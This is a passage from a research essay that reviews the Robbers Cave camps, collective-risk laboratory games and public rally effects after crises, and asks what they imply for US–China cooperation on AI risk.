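| Rattlers' ratings of Eagles that were unfavourable | 53% | 4.5% |
| Eagles' ratings of Rattlers that were unfavourable | 76.9% | 22.6% |

Given the groups' sizes, about 47 percent of the Rattlers' choices and 58 percent of the Eagles' would have gone to the other group if the boys had ignored group membership. On the last morning, neither group disproportionately disliked boys from the other, so the special hostility between them had gone. But both groups, especially the Eagles, still chose far more friends from their own side, so the boys had become friendly without becoming one group.

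Mason had risen to lead the Eagles during the tournament and still preferred to keep them apart from the Rattlers, but the other Eagles followed him less as the groups grew closer. Rival countries also have people whose standing depends on the rivalry, and they may be better placed to defend it than Mason was.

Sherif and colleagues credit the change to the whole series of goals. They write that friction returned after the boys had met the early challenges and began to disappear only as one joint task followed another. Habits formed in one task, such as taking turns, then spread to others. Their diary of events supports this description but cannot establish the cause, because no comparison group spent the same days without shared goals. Meanwhile, the tournament had ended, the cook had stopped the food fights, and the boys had had more time to cool down.

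The record also does not show how long the friendship between the two groups lasted. The researchers collected their last ratings five days after the water search and one day after the trip to Arkansas. Most of the boys had asked to travel home on one bus. At a stop on the way, the Rattlers spent a $5 prize on malted milks for everyone, knowing it would have paid for everything they wanted themselves. A few boys had exchanged addresses, but the researchers stopped observing at the bus station and did not follow up to see whether anyone used them. *The view from the boys* (Perry, 2014) describes two former Rattlers meeting in 2013 for the first time since the camp. Because they had been on the same side, their long separation hardly tests the reconciliation, but it does illustrate how little the camp friendships were tested afterward.

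### Why Sherif rejected a common enemy

Sherif had already tried a quicker method at his 1949 camp, where the staff united two hostile groups against a softball team from outside. In *Superordinate Goals in the Reduction of Intergroup Conflict*, Sherif calls the results effective but warns that uniting some groups against others leads to "larger and more devastating conflicts in the long run". Bazar is more critical, writing that the peace was only temporary and created a new conflict with a third group. Both accounts imply that a common enemy moves hostility elsewhere. A superordinate goal does not require an outside opponent.

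By this reasoning, Washington and Beijing could cooperate against an accident with their own AI systems without making a new enemy. If they united to stop a third country's AI programme, they would be joining forces against an outside group, as the campers did in the softball game.

At Robbers Cave, the distinction between a shared goal and a common enemy was less clear than Sherif's theory required. When the water failed, the staff mentioned that vandals had tampered with the system in the past, because they did not want the boys to blame the camp. The boys may so have had a vague enemy in mind when they searched for the fault. Nobody measured whether this helped to unite them.

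At the 1953 camp, the boys spent the first days together and made friends before the staff split them into two groups. Platow and Hunter (2014) report in *Necessarily collectivistic* that the competition that followed produced sportsmanship and mutual help, and that the experimenters resorted to faking a raid. A former staff member told Perry that some colleagues pulled down a tent, hoping one group would blame the other. He objected that the study was meant to be like watching a rat in a maze, and "you don't push the rat".

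The boys noticed they were being manipulated, and one of them found a staff notebook full of observations about the groups. *Camps, conflict and collectivism* (Reicher and Haslam, 2014) draws on unpublished notes by Herbert Kelman, who was involved in the study. The harder the experimenters pushed the groups toward conflict, the more the boys suspected that the adults were their real opponents, and the closer the two groups became. The experimenters had accidentally become a common enemy, and Sherif ended the camp early.

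Platow and Hunter instead think the opening days gave the boys a shared sense of "us", which made the later contests friendly. This matters for durable cooperation because people who think of themselves as one larger group may not need a new emergency to keep them together. But friendship at the start cannot be the whole explanation, because the 1949 camp also began with a friendship stage and its boys still turned on each other, as the researchers had planned. Sherif and colleagues say that in both camps the boys' preferences shifted from their first friends to their assigned groups. The 1953 camp stands out because the boys worked out who was stirring up the trouble.

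*A Critical Test of the Sherifs' Robber's Cave Experiments* (Tyerman and Spencer, 1983) provides better evidence on existing ties. Tyerman and Spencer studied scout troops at camp, whose members already knew each other well, instead of groups of strangers. Solidarity within each group fell during the camp, although Sherif's theory predicted it would grow. Relations between the groups varied with the groups' membership and motivation. The scouts did respond to appeals for cooperation between groups, much as the theory predicted. Platow and Hunter see the study as independent confirmation that a shared identity can keep competition friendly.

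Neither camp closely resembles the United States and China. The boys at Robbers Cave in 1954 had no history together, and the scouts already belonged to one movement, whereas the two governments have quarreled for decades and have no larger body to which both are loyal. At Robbers Cave, any common identity had to come from the shared tasks after the quarrel, and the boys' friendship choices suggest that it had only partly formed by the time they went home.

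### The adults in the camp

Perry, who worked in Sherif's archive and interviewed former staff and campers, argues that the adults at Robbers Cave steered events much more than detached observers would have. O. J. Harvey, who organised the camp, deliberately picked athletic boys because he and Sherif expected them to be more competitive. Perry writes that staff supplied the matches for the flag-burning, whereas Sherif and colleagues reported that one of the Eagles found them. The adults also did not object to bullying and food fights. Reicher and Haslam think the boys could reasonably have taken this silence as permission to fight.

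Sherif and colleagues openly reported some of their steering, including that they manipulated the tournament scores to keep the contest close and arranged the final treasure hunt so that the Eagles would win. They feared that the Eagles, who were the smaller group and already weakened by homesickness, would fall apart if they lost.

In *Behind the mask of science is the art of narrative*, Perry (2018) acknowledges the limits of her evidence. The archive's notes conceal the boys' names, and the men she found often remembered little and had only just learned that the camp was an experiment. Her book *The Lost Boys* also contains some reconstructed dialogue. But her main points rest on Harvey's testimony, the archive and Sherif's own account rather than on childhood memories.

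The criticism most weakens the claim that competition alone turned ordinary boys into enemies. It matters less for the shared goals, which the researchers always admitted to staging. Still, if the adults had been keeping the quarrel going, some of the peace may have come from their stopping. Perry writes that the final stage was a relief to the staff and the boys. A conflict about a week old that the organisers no longer wanted should be easier to end than one that benefits generals, companies and politicians.

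Platow and Hunter accept that the studies have faults but think the camps are worth more than most tidier experiments. Sherif's groups had histories, rules, leaders and things they cared about losing, and few laboratory studies come close to that. Platow and Hunter also find the contrast between the 1953 and 1954 camps informative, since only the 1953 boys had a chance to form a common identity before they competed. This is a good defence of the camps' realism, but it does not supply the missing comparison group or any information about what happened after the bus ride.

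### From boys to governments

In 1969 Sherif wrote in the Washington Post that "the world leaders should heed the lesson of the experiment", as Bazar recounts. The camp supports a limited lesson, that groups that despise each other can work together within hours if they urgently need the same thing. The goodwill may fade the same day, but further joint tasks and rules that the groups make themselves can help it last longer.

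But the staff chose only problems that were urgent, visible and solvable in an afternoon. The boys did not have to debate whether the water shortage was real, whereas governments disagree about whether AI could escape human control and cannot be sure that a joint effort would prevent it.

The boys also had little to gain by cheating. If the Eagles had refused to pull the rope, everyone would have seen it, and they would have gone hungry along with the Rattlers. Neither group could have used the other's effort on the truck to gain lasting power over it. The strongest temptation came when the groups had to pay for the film. One Rattler proposed that the Eagles pay the whole $15, and one Eagle proposed that his own group pay nothing. But the sums were small, and an open vote settled the matter. A state that secretly builds advanced AI while its rival holds back may expect a much larger reward.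 Games played for money restore some of the temptation to cheat, though the players are usually strangers with no quarrel to overcome.

Sherif wanted enforcement as well as shared goals. In a handwritten 1966 draft that Bazar reproduces, he called for a world organisation able to punish even the "mightiest & wealthiest nations" when they took the law into their own hands. The staff at Robbers Cave had that kind of authority throughout, even if they seldom used it.

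## Laboratory games in which a group faces a shared disaster

Unlike the boys at Robbers Cave, players in many laboratory games can save money by leaving the others to prevent a disaster. In the collective-risk game, each player starts with a sum of money and may pay some of it into a common account. If the group's total reaches a threshold, the players keep whatever they did not pay in. If it falls short, they lose most or all of that money, either for certain or with a stated probability.

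The biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced the game in 2008 to study climate negotiations. Barrett's treaty example borrows their six players, €40 for each player and €120 threshold. The players, all students, could pay €0, €2 or €4 in each of ten rounds. The researchers varied the chance that a group would lose everything if it fell short, and ten groups played at each level of risk. At 90 percent, five groups reached the threshold and the other five narrowly missed it. At 50 percent, only one group succeeded, and at 10 percent none did.

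A student who paid a fair share in a successful group kept €20. If nobody paid anything, each student would keep an average of €36 when the risk of disaster was 10 percent, €20 when it was 50 percent and €4 when it was 90 percent. Groups facing the 10 percent risk therefore did better on average by paying nothing. At 90 percent, students who paid their fair share in a successful group would keep five times as much as they would on average if nobody paid, yet half the groups failed. The students could not discuss a plan, so each had to guess what the others would pay.

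### When everyone knows where the danger begins

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, let the players talk before playing. They tested Barrett's prediction that uncertainty about the threshold harms cooperation far more than uncertainty about the damage from crossing it.

The 400 students, at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, played in groups of ten. Each could contribute up to 20 poker chips. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each, and every chip contributed earned each of the ten players €0.05. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each student lost €15. The group had only 100 cheap chips, so it had to contribute some expensive ones to avoid the loss. Before deciding, each student proposed a target for the group and pledged a personal contribution, but neither was binding. Each then contributed once,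 without seeing what the others gave. The instructions did not mention climate change.

Ten groups played each of four versions of the game. In one, the students knew both the threshold and the loss. In another, they knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20. In a third, they knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200 chips. In the last, they were unsure of both. A computerised wheel set the unknown values after everyone had contributed.

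Eight of the ten groups that knew both the size of the loss and the contribution threshold for avoiding disaster succeeded in avoiding it, as did all ten groups that were unsure only of the size of the loss. None of the 20 groups that were unsure of the threshold avoided disaster. Sixteen of them had contributed too little to have any chance, and the best of the other four had a 20 percent chance. Groups that knew the threshold contributed an average of 151 chips when the loss was certain and 156 when it was not. Groups that did not know the threshold contributed 77 when the loss was certain and 80 when it was not.

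The students who were unsure of the threshold proposed higher targets and pledged more, an average of nearly 16 chips compared with between 14 and 15 among students who knew the threshold. But about four-fifths of them gave less than they had pledged. They said afterwards that they had used their proposals and pledges mainly to encourage others to contribute. Among the students who knew the threshold, 98 percent gave at least what they had pledged. These students also trusted each other more, because each could see that the others had a strong reason to keep their word.

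Two groups failed even though they knew the threshold. In each, one student gave far less than promised, which was enough to bring the total below 150. A pact between two great powers would be at least as vulnerable to a single defector.

### How much uncertainty cooperation can survive

Barrett and Dannenberg's explanation depends on what one more chip is worth to its buyer. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, each extra chip within that range lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. Each player would lose €15 in a disaster, so the lower risk is worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also gets €0.05 back from the chip. An expensive chip therefore returns €0.20 to a buyer who paid €1 for it. It returns €2 to the ten players together, so they face a prisoner's dilemma in which the group gains from a purchase that no selfish member would make.

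If the threshold is somewhere between 145 and 155, each chip lowers the chance of disaster by ten percentage points and returns €1.55 to its buyer. Contributing then pays as long as the others also contribute, so the game becomes one of coordination. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested where this change happens. They report results for 500 students, again in groups of ten, with ten groups for each of five ranges.

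| Threshold | Return to the buyer on the last €1 chip, if the others cooperate fully | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The six other groups in the 145–155 version each had at least a 30 percent chance of escaping the disaster, while no group in the 140–160 version escaped. Cooperation therefore broke down about where the theory predicted, once an expensive chip returned less than it cost. Honesty declined more gradually. The figures in the first and last rows match those in the 2012 paper, so the two papers probably share those groups. If so, the later paper adds evidence about the three middle ranges but does not replicate the original result.

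In theory, cooperation can survive an uncertain threshold if the range of possible thresholds is narrow enough. The widest such range equals the loss divided by the net cost of an expensive chip, which in this game is €15 divided by €0.95, or about 16 chips. With a loss of €95, the limit would have been 100 chips. Officials who thought that crossing AI's unknown danger line would kill everyone might therefore still hold back, although the more they would give up by holding back, the narrower the range becomes. Barrett and Dannenberg did not vary the loss and the range together, so their games did not test this part of the theory.

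### Warnings that arrive halfway through

If uncertainty is the problem, better science might solve it. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested this by giving some groups a warning partway through the game. The 240 participants, recruited at the University of Western Australia, played in groups of six, with ten groups for each version. The rules were close to Milinski's. Each player had $40 and ten rounds to contribute, but a group that fell short was certain to lose 90 percent of its remaining money. Players saw everyone's contributions after each round, and they made proposals and pledges at the start and again at the halfway point.

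One set of groups knew that the threshold was $120. The others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Just before the sixth round, some of these uncertain groups learned from an unexpected announcement that the range was narrower. For some it shrank by 70 percent, to between $84 and $156, and for others by 90 percent, to between $108 and $132.

| What the groups knew | Average total paid | Groups that paid at least $120 | Average chance of avoiding disaster |
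|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold exactly $120 | $119 | 90% | 90% |
| $0–$240 throughout | $101 | 30% | 42% |
| $0–$240, then $84–$156 | $109 | 40% | 38% |
| $0–$240, then $108–$132 | $124 | 70% | 61% |

The less precise warning made no reliable difference. The more precise one clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game and more than doubled the share of groups that paid at least $120, the average value of the threshold. With only ten groups for each version, however, the improvement in success was not statistically significant. It is also smaller in the last column, which accounts for the even chance of disaster that a group paying exactly $120 still faced. A group could have guaranteed its safety by paying $132, only $2 more per person than the $120 target, but just two of the ten groups that received the more precise warning paid that much.

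Even the groups that received no warning did better than those in Barrett and Dannenberg's game, where an uncertain threshold led to almost certain failure. Hurlstone and colleagues caution that the studies differ in several ways, but suggest that uncertainty does less damage when the game is repeated. Over ten rounds, players can watch each other and respond, while a player who contributes only once can rely only on promises.

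A scientific warning may also reveal that the danger is closer than people thought. Hurlstone, White and Newell tested this case in a larger experiment, reported in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* (2026). They recruited 750 adults online in the United Kingdom and put them in groups of five, with 25 groups playing each of six versions of the game. Each player had 40 tokens, worth £0.50 each, and could contribute up to four in each of ten rounds. As before, groups that missed the threshold lost 90 percent of what they had left.

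Two versions had a known threshold, 100 tokens in one and 150 in the other. Two had an uncertain threshold, between 50 and 150 for one and between 100 and 200 for the other. In the two warning versions, players began with the 50–150 range and learned halfway through that the threshold was between 135 and 165 in one version, or between 145 and 155 in the other.

| Threshold | Groups that paid at least 100 | Groups that paid at least 150 |
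|---|---|---|
| Exactly 100 | 100% | not compared |
| 50–150 | 80% | not compared |
| Exactly 150 | nearly all | 64% |
| 100–200 | nearly all | 28% |
| 50–150, then 135–165 | about 90% | 28% |
| 50–150, then 145–155 | 100% | 36% |

Both warnings made people contribute much more in the second half, and almost all the warned groups contributed at least 100 tokens, which would have been enough if the original average had been right. But only 36 percent of them reached 150, compared with 28 percent of groups that had faced the 100–200 range from the start, and that difference could easily be chance.

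The warning also came late. A group that had contributed 50 tokens by halfway was on course for the old average threshold of 100. All five players would have had to contribute the maximum in every remaining round to reach 150.

The 64 percent is the most discouraging figure in the experiment, because those groups knew the threshold exactly and had the whole game to reach it. Paying a fair share of 150 tokens left each player with ten tokens (£5). If the group failed, someone who had paid nothing kept four tokens (£2), and someone who had paid a fair share kept £0.50. When prevention is this expensive, people have little to gain by trusting each other, even with perfect knowledge. Officials who expect great wealth from AI might see a long halt to its development in a similar way.

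Players' opening pledges hardly predicted what their groups eventually paid, but the pledges they made halfway through predicted it much better. Hurlstone and colleagues therefore suggest requiring governments to submit new commitments after a scientific warning. They also think warnings need support from rewards, punishments or concern for reputation. An AI accident would probably resemble their less precise warning. It might convince governments that the danger was real, and perhaps closer than they had believed, without showing which system would be the first that people could not control.

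### When the danger recedes

All these games end as soon as the group has escaped or failed, so they provide little evidence about durable cooperation. An experiment in *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms* (Szekely, Lipari and colleagues, 2021) provides better evidence, because it lasted 30 days and the risk changed partway through. On each of 28 days, the 286 participants joined new groups of six strangers and received 100 points each. A group that contributed 300 points was safe for that day. A group that fell short had a 90 percent chance of losing all its points in one half of the experiment and a 60 percent chance in the other. Some participants faced the higher risk first, and the others faced the lower risk first.

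Groups reached the threshold 75 percent of the time under the higher risk and 48 percent under the lower. Contributions rose immediately when the risk rose but declined only slowly when it fell. *Assessing the effects of pandemic risk on cooperation and social norms* (Vriens, Szekely and colleagues, 2024) describes cooperation that began under high risk as "sticky".

Szekely and colleagues trace this persistence to social norms, meaning shared expectations about what people do and ought to do. They asked participants how much they would contribute in various situations. Participants evidently cared what strangers thought was right, even when those strangers did not act on it. When most of the group contributed little and thought that was enough, the average answer was 34 points. It was 49 when most contributed little but thought people ought to give at least half their points, and 52 when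 most gave at least half and thought others should too.

This is the best laboratory evidence that cooperation can outlast some of the fear that produced it, but the danger never disappeared. Cooperation was still worthwhile at a risk of 60 percent, though less so. A player who contributed a fair share in a successful group kept 50 points, while players in a group that contributed nothing would keep 40 on average. The experiment does not show how long a norm would survive if the risk fell so low that players did better by breaking it, as happens with the pact in the theory section's worked example when officials become less worried.

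Vriens and colleagues repeated the experiment in Spain in June 2020, with 293 new participants from the same population, to see whether COVID-19 had made people more cooperative. They expected larger contributions and more success than in 2018, but both stayed about the same, and the norms became only slightly stronger. The pandemic threatened everyone in the experiment, but contributing points did nothing to reduce it. Some other studies found that people gave more to charity during the pandemic, while others did not. The Spanish result suggests that fear of one danger does not automatically improve cooperation on an unrelated problem, so even a successful AI agreement might do little for a dispute over trade or territory.

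### Competing against another group

In the collective-risk game, the threat comes from nature or bad luck. In *The Enemy of My Enemy* (2025), Stringhi, Gil-Gallen and Albertazzi instead studied the effect of an outside group (a journal published a later version in 2026 as *Unity through rivalry*). In Nice, 94 participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs. If both players cooperated, each earned 32 points, and if both defected, each earned 25. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the other player 12. After each round there was a 75 percent chance of another with the same partner, and when a series ended, everyone changed partners.

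For about half the participants, each pair also competed against another pair to earn the most points. The winners received no prize, and neither pair could affect the other's earnings. In the first round of each series, 55 percent of these players cooperated, compared with 39 percent of those who had no rival pair. Over all rounds, the rates were 36 percent and 31 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the gap widened with experience, and in the last quarter of the decisions Stringhi and colleagues found it significant both in first rounds and over all rounds.

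Competition also changed players' strategies. The researchers estimate that the share who always defected fell from 38 to 23 percent, while the share playing a strategy called Grim rose from 6 to 19 percent. A Grim player cooperates until the partner defects once, and then never cooperates with that partner again. Competition therefore made people more willing to begin cooperating, but many of them stopped permanently after one defection. Between governments, that kind of cooperation could end by mistake, because a satellite photograph or an intelligence report can be wrong.

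The rival pair was a mild common enemy, since it could not harm anyone. Stringhi and colleagues say their conclusions may not apply where groups can sabotage each other. They also never removed the competition once players were used to it, so the experiment cannot show whether partners would have kept cooperating without a rival.

### What the games leave out

In the collective-risk games, no player profits from another's ruin. Everyone faces the same loss, and a player who ends up with £5 has no reason to care whether the others have more. Governments do care about their relative position. In Barrett and Dannenberg's 145–155 version, the last chip was worth €0.55 more to its buyer than it cost, so a bonus of €0.56 for each chip a player held back would have been enough to remove the incentive to contribute.

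Most of these players also start with equal resources. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an exception by Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues, in which the computer made three players pay the maximum for three rounds while the other three paid nothing. When the players could choose for themselves, the three who had paid nothing, and so were richer, continued to pay much less. Groups did far better if players could announce what they intended to give, because the rich could promise to make up the difference and the poor believed them. This is mildly encouraging for a pact between a leader and a follower in AI, but in the experiment every player could check whether the rich were paying.

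In all the repeated games, the computer reports each contribution accurately, so no player can pay nothing and claim to have paid four tokens. Anyone who breaks a promise does so in full view of the group, which means the experiments have perfect verification. In Barrett and Dannenberg's single-round game, players could not see what others had given until it was too late to respond, but the computer still counted the contributions correctly. The researchers did not test whether cooperation survives when a player can secretly take back a contribution, as a state with a hidden AI project would.

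In these games, the same person also makes all of a player's decisions, for half an hour or at most a month. In Szekely and colleagues' experiment, norms lasted even though partners changed daily, but nobody had to honour a predecessor's pledge. A new president, by contrast, may have won office by attacking the agreement the previous one signed. Players also cannot withdraw what they have paid in, but a government that has paused a training run can restart it the next day.

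## Public unity after a shock, and how fast it fades

Unlike players in a laboratory game, an elected leader who strikes a bargain with a rival state needs voters to accept it. A sudden danger from abroad may help, because it often raises public support for whoever is in power, which political scientists call the rally effect. This effect offers the longest record of unity under threat, since the polling company Gallup has been asking Americans since 1938 whether they approve of their president. But a rally unites citizens behind their own government and may harden them against a rival state, so it can help international cooperation only by giving leaders more room to act.

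### Why people rally

The political scientist John Mueller described the effect in *Presidential Popularity from Truman to Johnson* (1970). He analysed about 300 Gallup polls from 1945 to January 1969 to estimate how far a president's popularity depended on time in office, the economy, war and major international events. His definition of these events, quoted in *Anatomy of a Rally Effect* (Hetherington and Nelson, 2003), requires that they be international, directly involve the United States and particularly the president, and be "specific, dramatic, and sharply focused". His examples include American intervention in Korea and the Soviet launch of Sputnik. Mueller found that the public reacted to good and bad events in about the same way. Kennedy's approval peaked after the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs, although Mueller pointed out that Kennedy was also still new in office.

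Richard Brody later extended the analysis to the Reagan years. He found that more than three-quarters of sudden military interventions, major diplomatic actions and dramatic technological developments led to rallies. Summits between American and Soviet leaders, also on Mueller's list, were as likely to lower a president's approval as to raise it.

Some scholars explain rallies by patriotism. The American president is head of state as well as head of government, and in a crisis people may see a national symbol instead of a party politician. Brody thought rallies depended on opposition leaders. When they say nothing against the president, or offer cautious support, journalists have no criticism to report, and the public concludes that the president must be doing well. Brody thought patriotism could not explain why Americans rallied in 1975, when Cambodian forces seized the merchant ship Mayaguez,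 but not in 1968, when North Korea captured the navy ship Pueblo.

Hetherington and Nelson reply that President Ford sent Marines to rescue the Mayaguez, while President Johnson left the Pueblo in captivity. They also think Brody may have cause and effect backwards, because opposition leaders often keep quiet once they see that the public has rallied. In 1979 the Republican presidential candidate John Connally criticised President Carter the day after Iranians took American hostages in Tehran. The public reaction was so hostile that Connally reversed himself. Hetherington and Nelson conclude that patriotism explains how rallies start, and that the behaviour of opposition leaders explains much of how long they last. If so, a government's opponents can end a rally even if the danger has not lessened.

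### The largest rally on record

In its last poll before the attacks of 11 September 2001, Gallup (2001) found that 51 percent of Americans approved of President George W. Bush, down from 57 percent in mid-August. Within days of the attacks, his approval rose to 86 percent, the largest jump Gallup had ever measured. It reached 90 percent a week later, after Bush called for a war on terrorism in a national address (Moore, *Bush Job Approval Highest in Gallup History*).

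| Gallup poll | Approved of Bush |
|---|---|
| 7–10 September 2001 | 51% |
| 15 September 2001 | 86% |
| 21–22 September 2001 | 90% |
| About March 2002 | 80% |
| 20–22 September 2002 | 66% |
| Early November 2002 | 68% |
| 24–26 June 2005 | 45% |
| 31 October–2 November 2008 | 25% |
| 9–11 January 2009 | 34% |

Gallup's *Bush Approval Ratings One Year After the Peak* (2002) reports that Bush's approval fell about six points every three months. It stayed within five points of its peak for 16 weeks, compared with one to four weeks for most earlier presidents. The June 2005 figure comes from Carroll's *Historical Look at Presidential Disapproval Ratings* (2005), and the last two figures come from Gallup's *Bush Presidency Closes With 34% Approval, 61% Disapproval*. The final rise was probably the small bounce that presidents often get on leaving office.

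Bush's approval seems to have taken more than two years to fall back to its level before the September 11 attacks. RealClearPolling's *President Bush Job Approval*, which averages many pollsters' results, gives 58.7 percent for 2003 and 49.7 percent for 2004. But not all of this support came from the attacks, because the 2003 invasion of Iraq also produced a rally.

Approval is also an imperfect measure of unity, since a president can stay popular with one party after losing the other. Hetherington and Nelson's figures by party show how quickly Republicans and Democrats united and then divided again.

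| Approved of Bush | August 2001 | 21 September 2001 | Early October 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 89% | 98% | 95% |
| Democrats | 28% | 84% | 45% |
| Gap between the parties | 61 points | 14 points | 50 points |

In just over a year, the gap had widened again by about three-quarters of the amount it had narrowed. Democratic leaders mostly kept supporting Bush's conduct of the war on terrorism, but they attacked him on energy policy, corporate scandals and the economy.

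Trust in government faded even faster. In March 2001, 30 percent of Americans said they trusted the federal government to do what was right always or most of the time. That share rose to 64 percent two weeks after the attacks, then fell to 49 percent by December. It held steady until April 2002 and dropped another 13 points by July, close to its level before the attacks.

An ABC News poll in January 2002 helps explain why. When asked about trust in government on matters like health care and education, 38 percent of people gave trusting answers, compared with 69 percent when asked about national security and terrorism. Hetherington and Nelson infer that the attacks had changed which part of government people had in mind, and that trust fell when people went back to their usual concerns. On this reading, Americans had not become more trusting in general. This fits the Spanish experiment in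 which the pandemic barely changed contributions to an unrelated problem.

### The two-to-eight-month estimate

Most rallies are much smaller. William Baker and John Oneal studied American military disputes from 1933 to 1992 and found that the average rally was slight. Gallup lists only 16 rallies of ten points or more in 60 years, none of them under Ronald Reagan. Morris (2026), in *I graphed every president's approval rating during "rally around the flag" events*, found that only the Second World War, the 1991 Gulf War and the 2003 invasion of Iraq clearly raised net approval (the share who approve minus the share who disapprove) by ten points or more.

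*Rally 'round the flag effects are not for all* (Colloca, Roccato and Russo, 2024) summarises earlier research as showing that rallies usually last two to eight months, after which party politics returns to normal and trust falls back to its earlier level. As a rough check, Gallup's list has 13 events besides two about President Clinton's personal scandals and the attacks of 2001, which were too recent for Gallup to say how long their effect would last. Eight of the 13 rallies lasted two to eight months, three were shorter and two were longer. The longest lasted 41 weeks after the start of the Gulf War, and the median was 19 weeks, a little over four months. Gallup warns that its durations for the 1940s to the 1960s are unreliable because pollsters asked less often then.

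The pandemic allowed a better test, because several research teams surveyed the same people repeatedly. A change in the average therefore could not come from a different mix of respondents. But Colloca and colleagues observe that most COVID-19 studies had no measurement from before the pandemic, so the researchers had to assume that a rally had occurred.

*From rally to reality* (Zoch and Wamsler, 2024) used a panel of 21,001 people in Germany that ran from 2017 to 2022, so it measured trust before the pandemic. Political trust rose when the pandemic began and stayed higher into early 2021, so the rally lasted at least a year. Trust fell significantly in 2021 and 2022. Infection rates had little influence on trust, but stricter government measures helped to explain the later decline. The virus was still spreading, so the Germans who lost trust were apparently reacting to the burden of those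 measures.

England's rally was much shorter. Other polls found one in spring 2020, but it had disappeared by October 2020, when Boehm, Boadu and colleagues (2023) began the survey reported in *Public trust in the Government to control the spread of COVID-19*. They recruited 1,899 smartphone users and based their main analysis on the 873 who answered all eight rounds of questions through December 2021. They attribute the rally's disappearance partly to the news that the prime minister's chief adviser, Dominic Cummings, had broken lockdown rules.

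Trust in the government to control the virus then moved in the opposite direction from case numbers. It was lowest, at 28 percent, around the start of January 2021, when cases were at their highest. It peaked at 44 percent that March, when cases were at their lowest and the vaccination campaign was going well. By then people seem to have been judging the government on its results. Party loyalty also mattered. The odds of trusting the Conservative government were about nine times as high for Conservative supporters as for other respondents.

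Colloca and colleagues surveyed Italians seven times between June 2019 and October 2022. Trust in parties, parliament and local government rose in the first weeks of the pandemic and later fell below its starting point. Trust in the European Union and the United Nations fell between June 2019 and April 2020, then returned to its earlier level. So when a virus threatened every country at once, Italians at first trusted their own politicians more and the bodies through which countries cooperate less. The researchers link this to a widespread feeling that each country was looking after only itself.

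*Who rallies around the flag* (Hegewald and Schraff, 2022) followed 1,832 people in the Netherlands before and during the first wave of Covid-19. Political trust rose strongly among older people as cases increased, but not among the young, who were in less danger from the virus and perhaps suffered more from lockdown. Trust also rose most steeply among people on low incomes, people unhappy with the economy and supporters of populist parties, who had trusted politicians least beforehand. Hegewald and Schraff suspect that anxiety led these groups to set their scepticism aside. If that is right, a rally depends on who feels endangered, and the people it newly wins over may also be the first to lose trust again when they calm down.

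Two to eight months is a fair guess for how long an ordinary rally lasts, but not a reliable rule. Germany's lasted longer and Bush's much longer, while several on Gallup's list ended within two months. The estimate also depends on what is measured, since the rise in Bush's approval lasted longer than either the surge of trust in government or the agreement between the parties.

### Ukraine and Iran

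Ukraine has had a longer rally under a far greater threat. In polls by the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology, the share of Ukrainians who trusted President Volodymyr Zelensky rose from 27 percent in December 2021 to 90 percent in May 2022, three months after Russia's full-scale invasion. Trust was still 77 percent in December 2023 but had fallen to 52 percent a year later. It climbed back to nearly 70 percent in March 2025, after President Trump quarrelled with Zelensky on camera at the White House. So the rally weakened while Russia was still attacking, and a new affront from abroad partly revived it. The later polls could not reach people in occupied territory, so the comparison with 2021 is imperfect.

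The American war with Iran in 2026 produced no rally. The United States and Israel attacked on 28 February and killed Iran's supreme leader. Ramsay and Gallagher reviewed American polls from the first two months in *War with No Rally-Round-the-Flag* (2026). In the New York Times average, Trump's approval was 41 percent just before the war and 39 percent on 7 April, when the two sides announced a ceasefire. RealClearPolling's *How Trump's Approval Stacks Up Against Modern Wartime Presidents* (2026) found a slightly larger drop, from 43.5 to about 40.9 percent. Trump was also imposing tariffs and pursuing an aggressive immigration policy, so his approval ratings alone cannot isolate the war's effect.

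Polls about the war itself show the same pattern. Fox News found Americans evenly split in the first days, and CNN found 41 percent in favour of military action. From mid-March onward, support was no higher than 40 percent on any general question that Ramsay and Gallagher reviewed, and by late July a Quinnipiac University poll found 30 percent in support and 60 percent opposed. *How views on Trump's handling of Iran have shifted* (Sanders and Catalini, 2026) reports that most Americans said the war had not been worth fighting. About four in five Democrats and three in five independents did not support it, so the parties stayed as far apart as before.

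In the Fox News poll, 61 percent of Americans called Iran a real national security threat. But in a Quinnipiac poll from early March, most people did not think the threat had been imminent (55 percent according to The Washington Times (2026), 59 percent according to Ramsay and Gallagher). Tim Malloy, a Quinnipiac analyst, contrasted this with the attack on the World Trade Center. Only 27 percent told CNN that the United States had tried hard enough at diplomacy before using force.

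The Council on Foreign Relations traces much of Trump's later loss of support to the war's effect on the economy. Rising petrol prices surely hurt him, but they cannot explain why more people opposed the war than supported it in nearly all the earliest polls. Both accounts of the rally effect fit the evidence. Americans had not suffered an attack that would stir patriotic feeling, and Democrats did not keep quiet. Some members of Congress tried to restrict Trump's power to continue the war. Hetherington and Nelson's objection to Brody applies here too, because the Democrats may have spoken up only after seeing that the public had not rallied.

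In one case, most Americans believed a threat was real, but it did not lead them to support their president, because they did not think it was urgent and doubted his approach. This may be the most useful finding for anyone who expects AI to unite people.

### Experiments on a divided public

A rally in the polls does not show that people think better of their opponents at home, which would be a closer parallel to reconciliation between rival countries. Many American writers have hoped that fear of China would unite Democrats and Republicans, as fear of the Soviet Union supposedly once did. The political scientist Rachel Myrick tested this idea in three studies in *Do External Threats Unite or Divide?* (2021).

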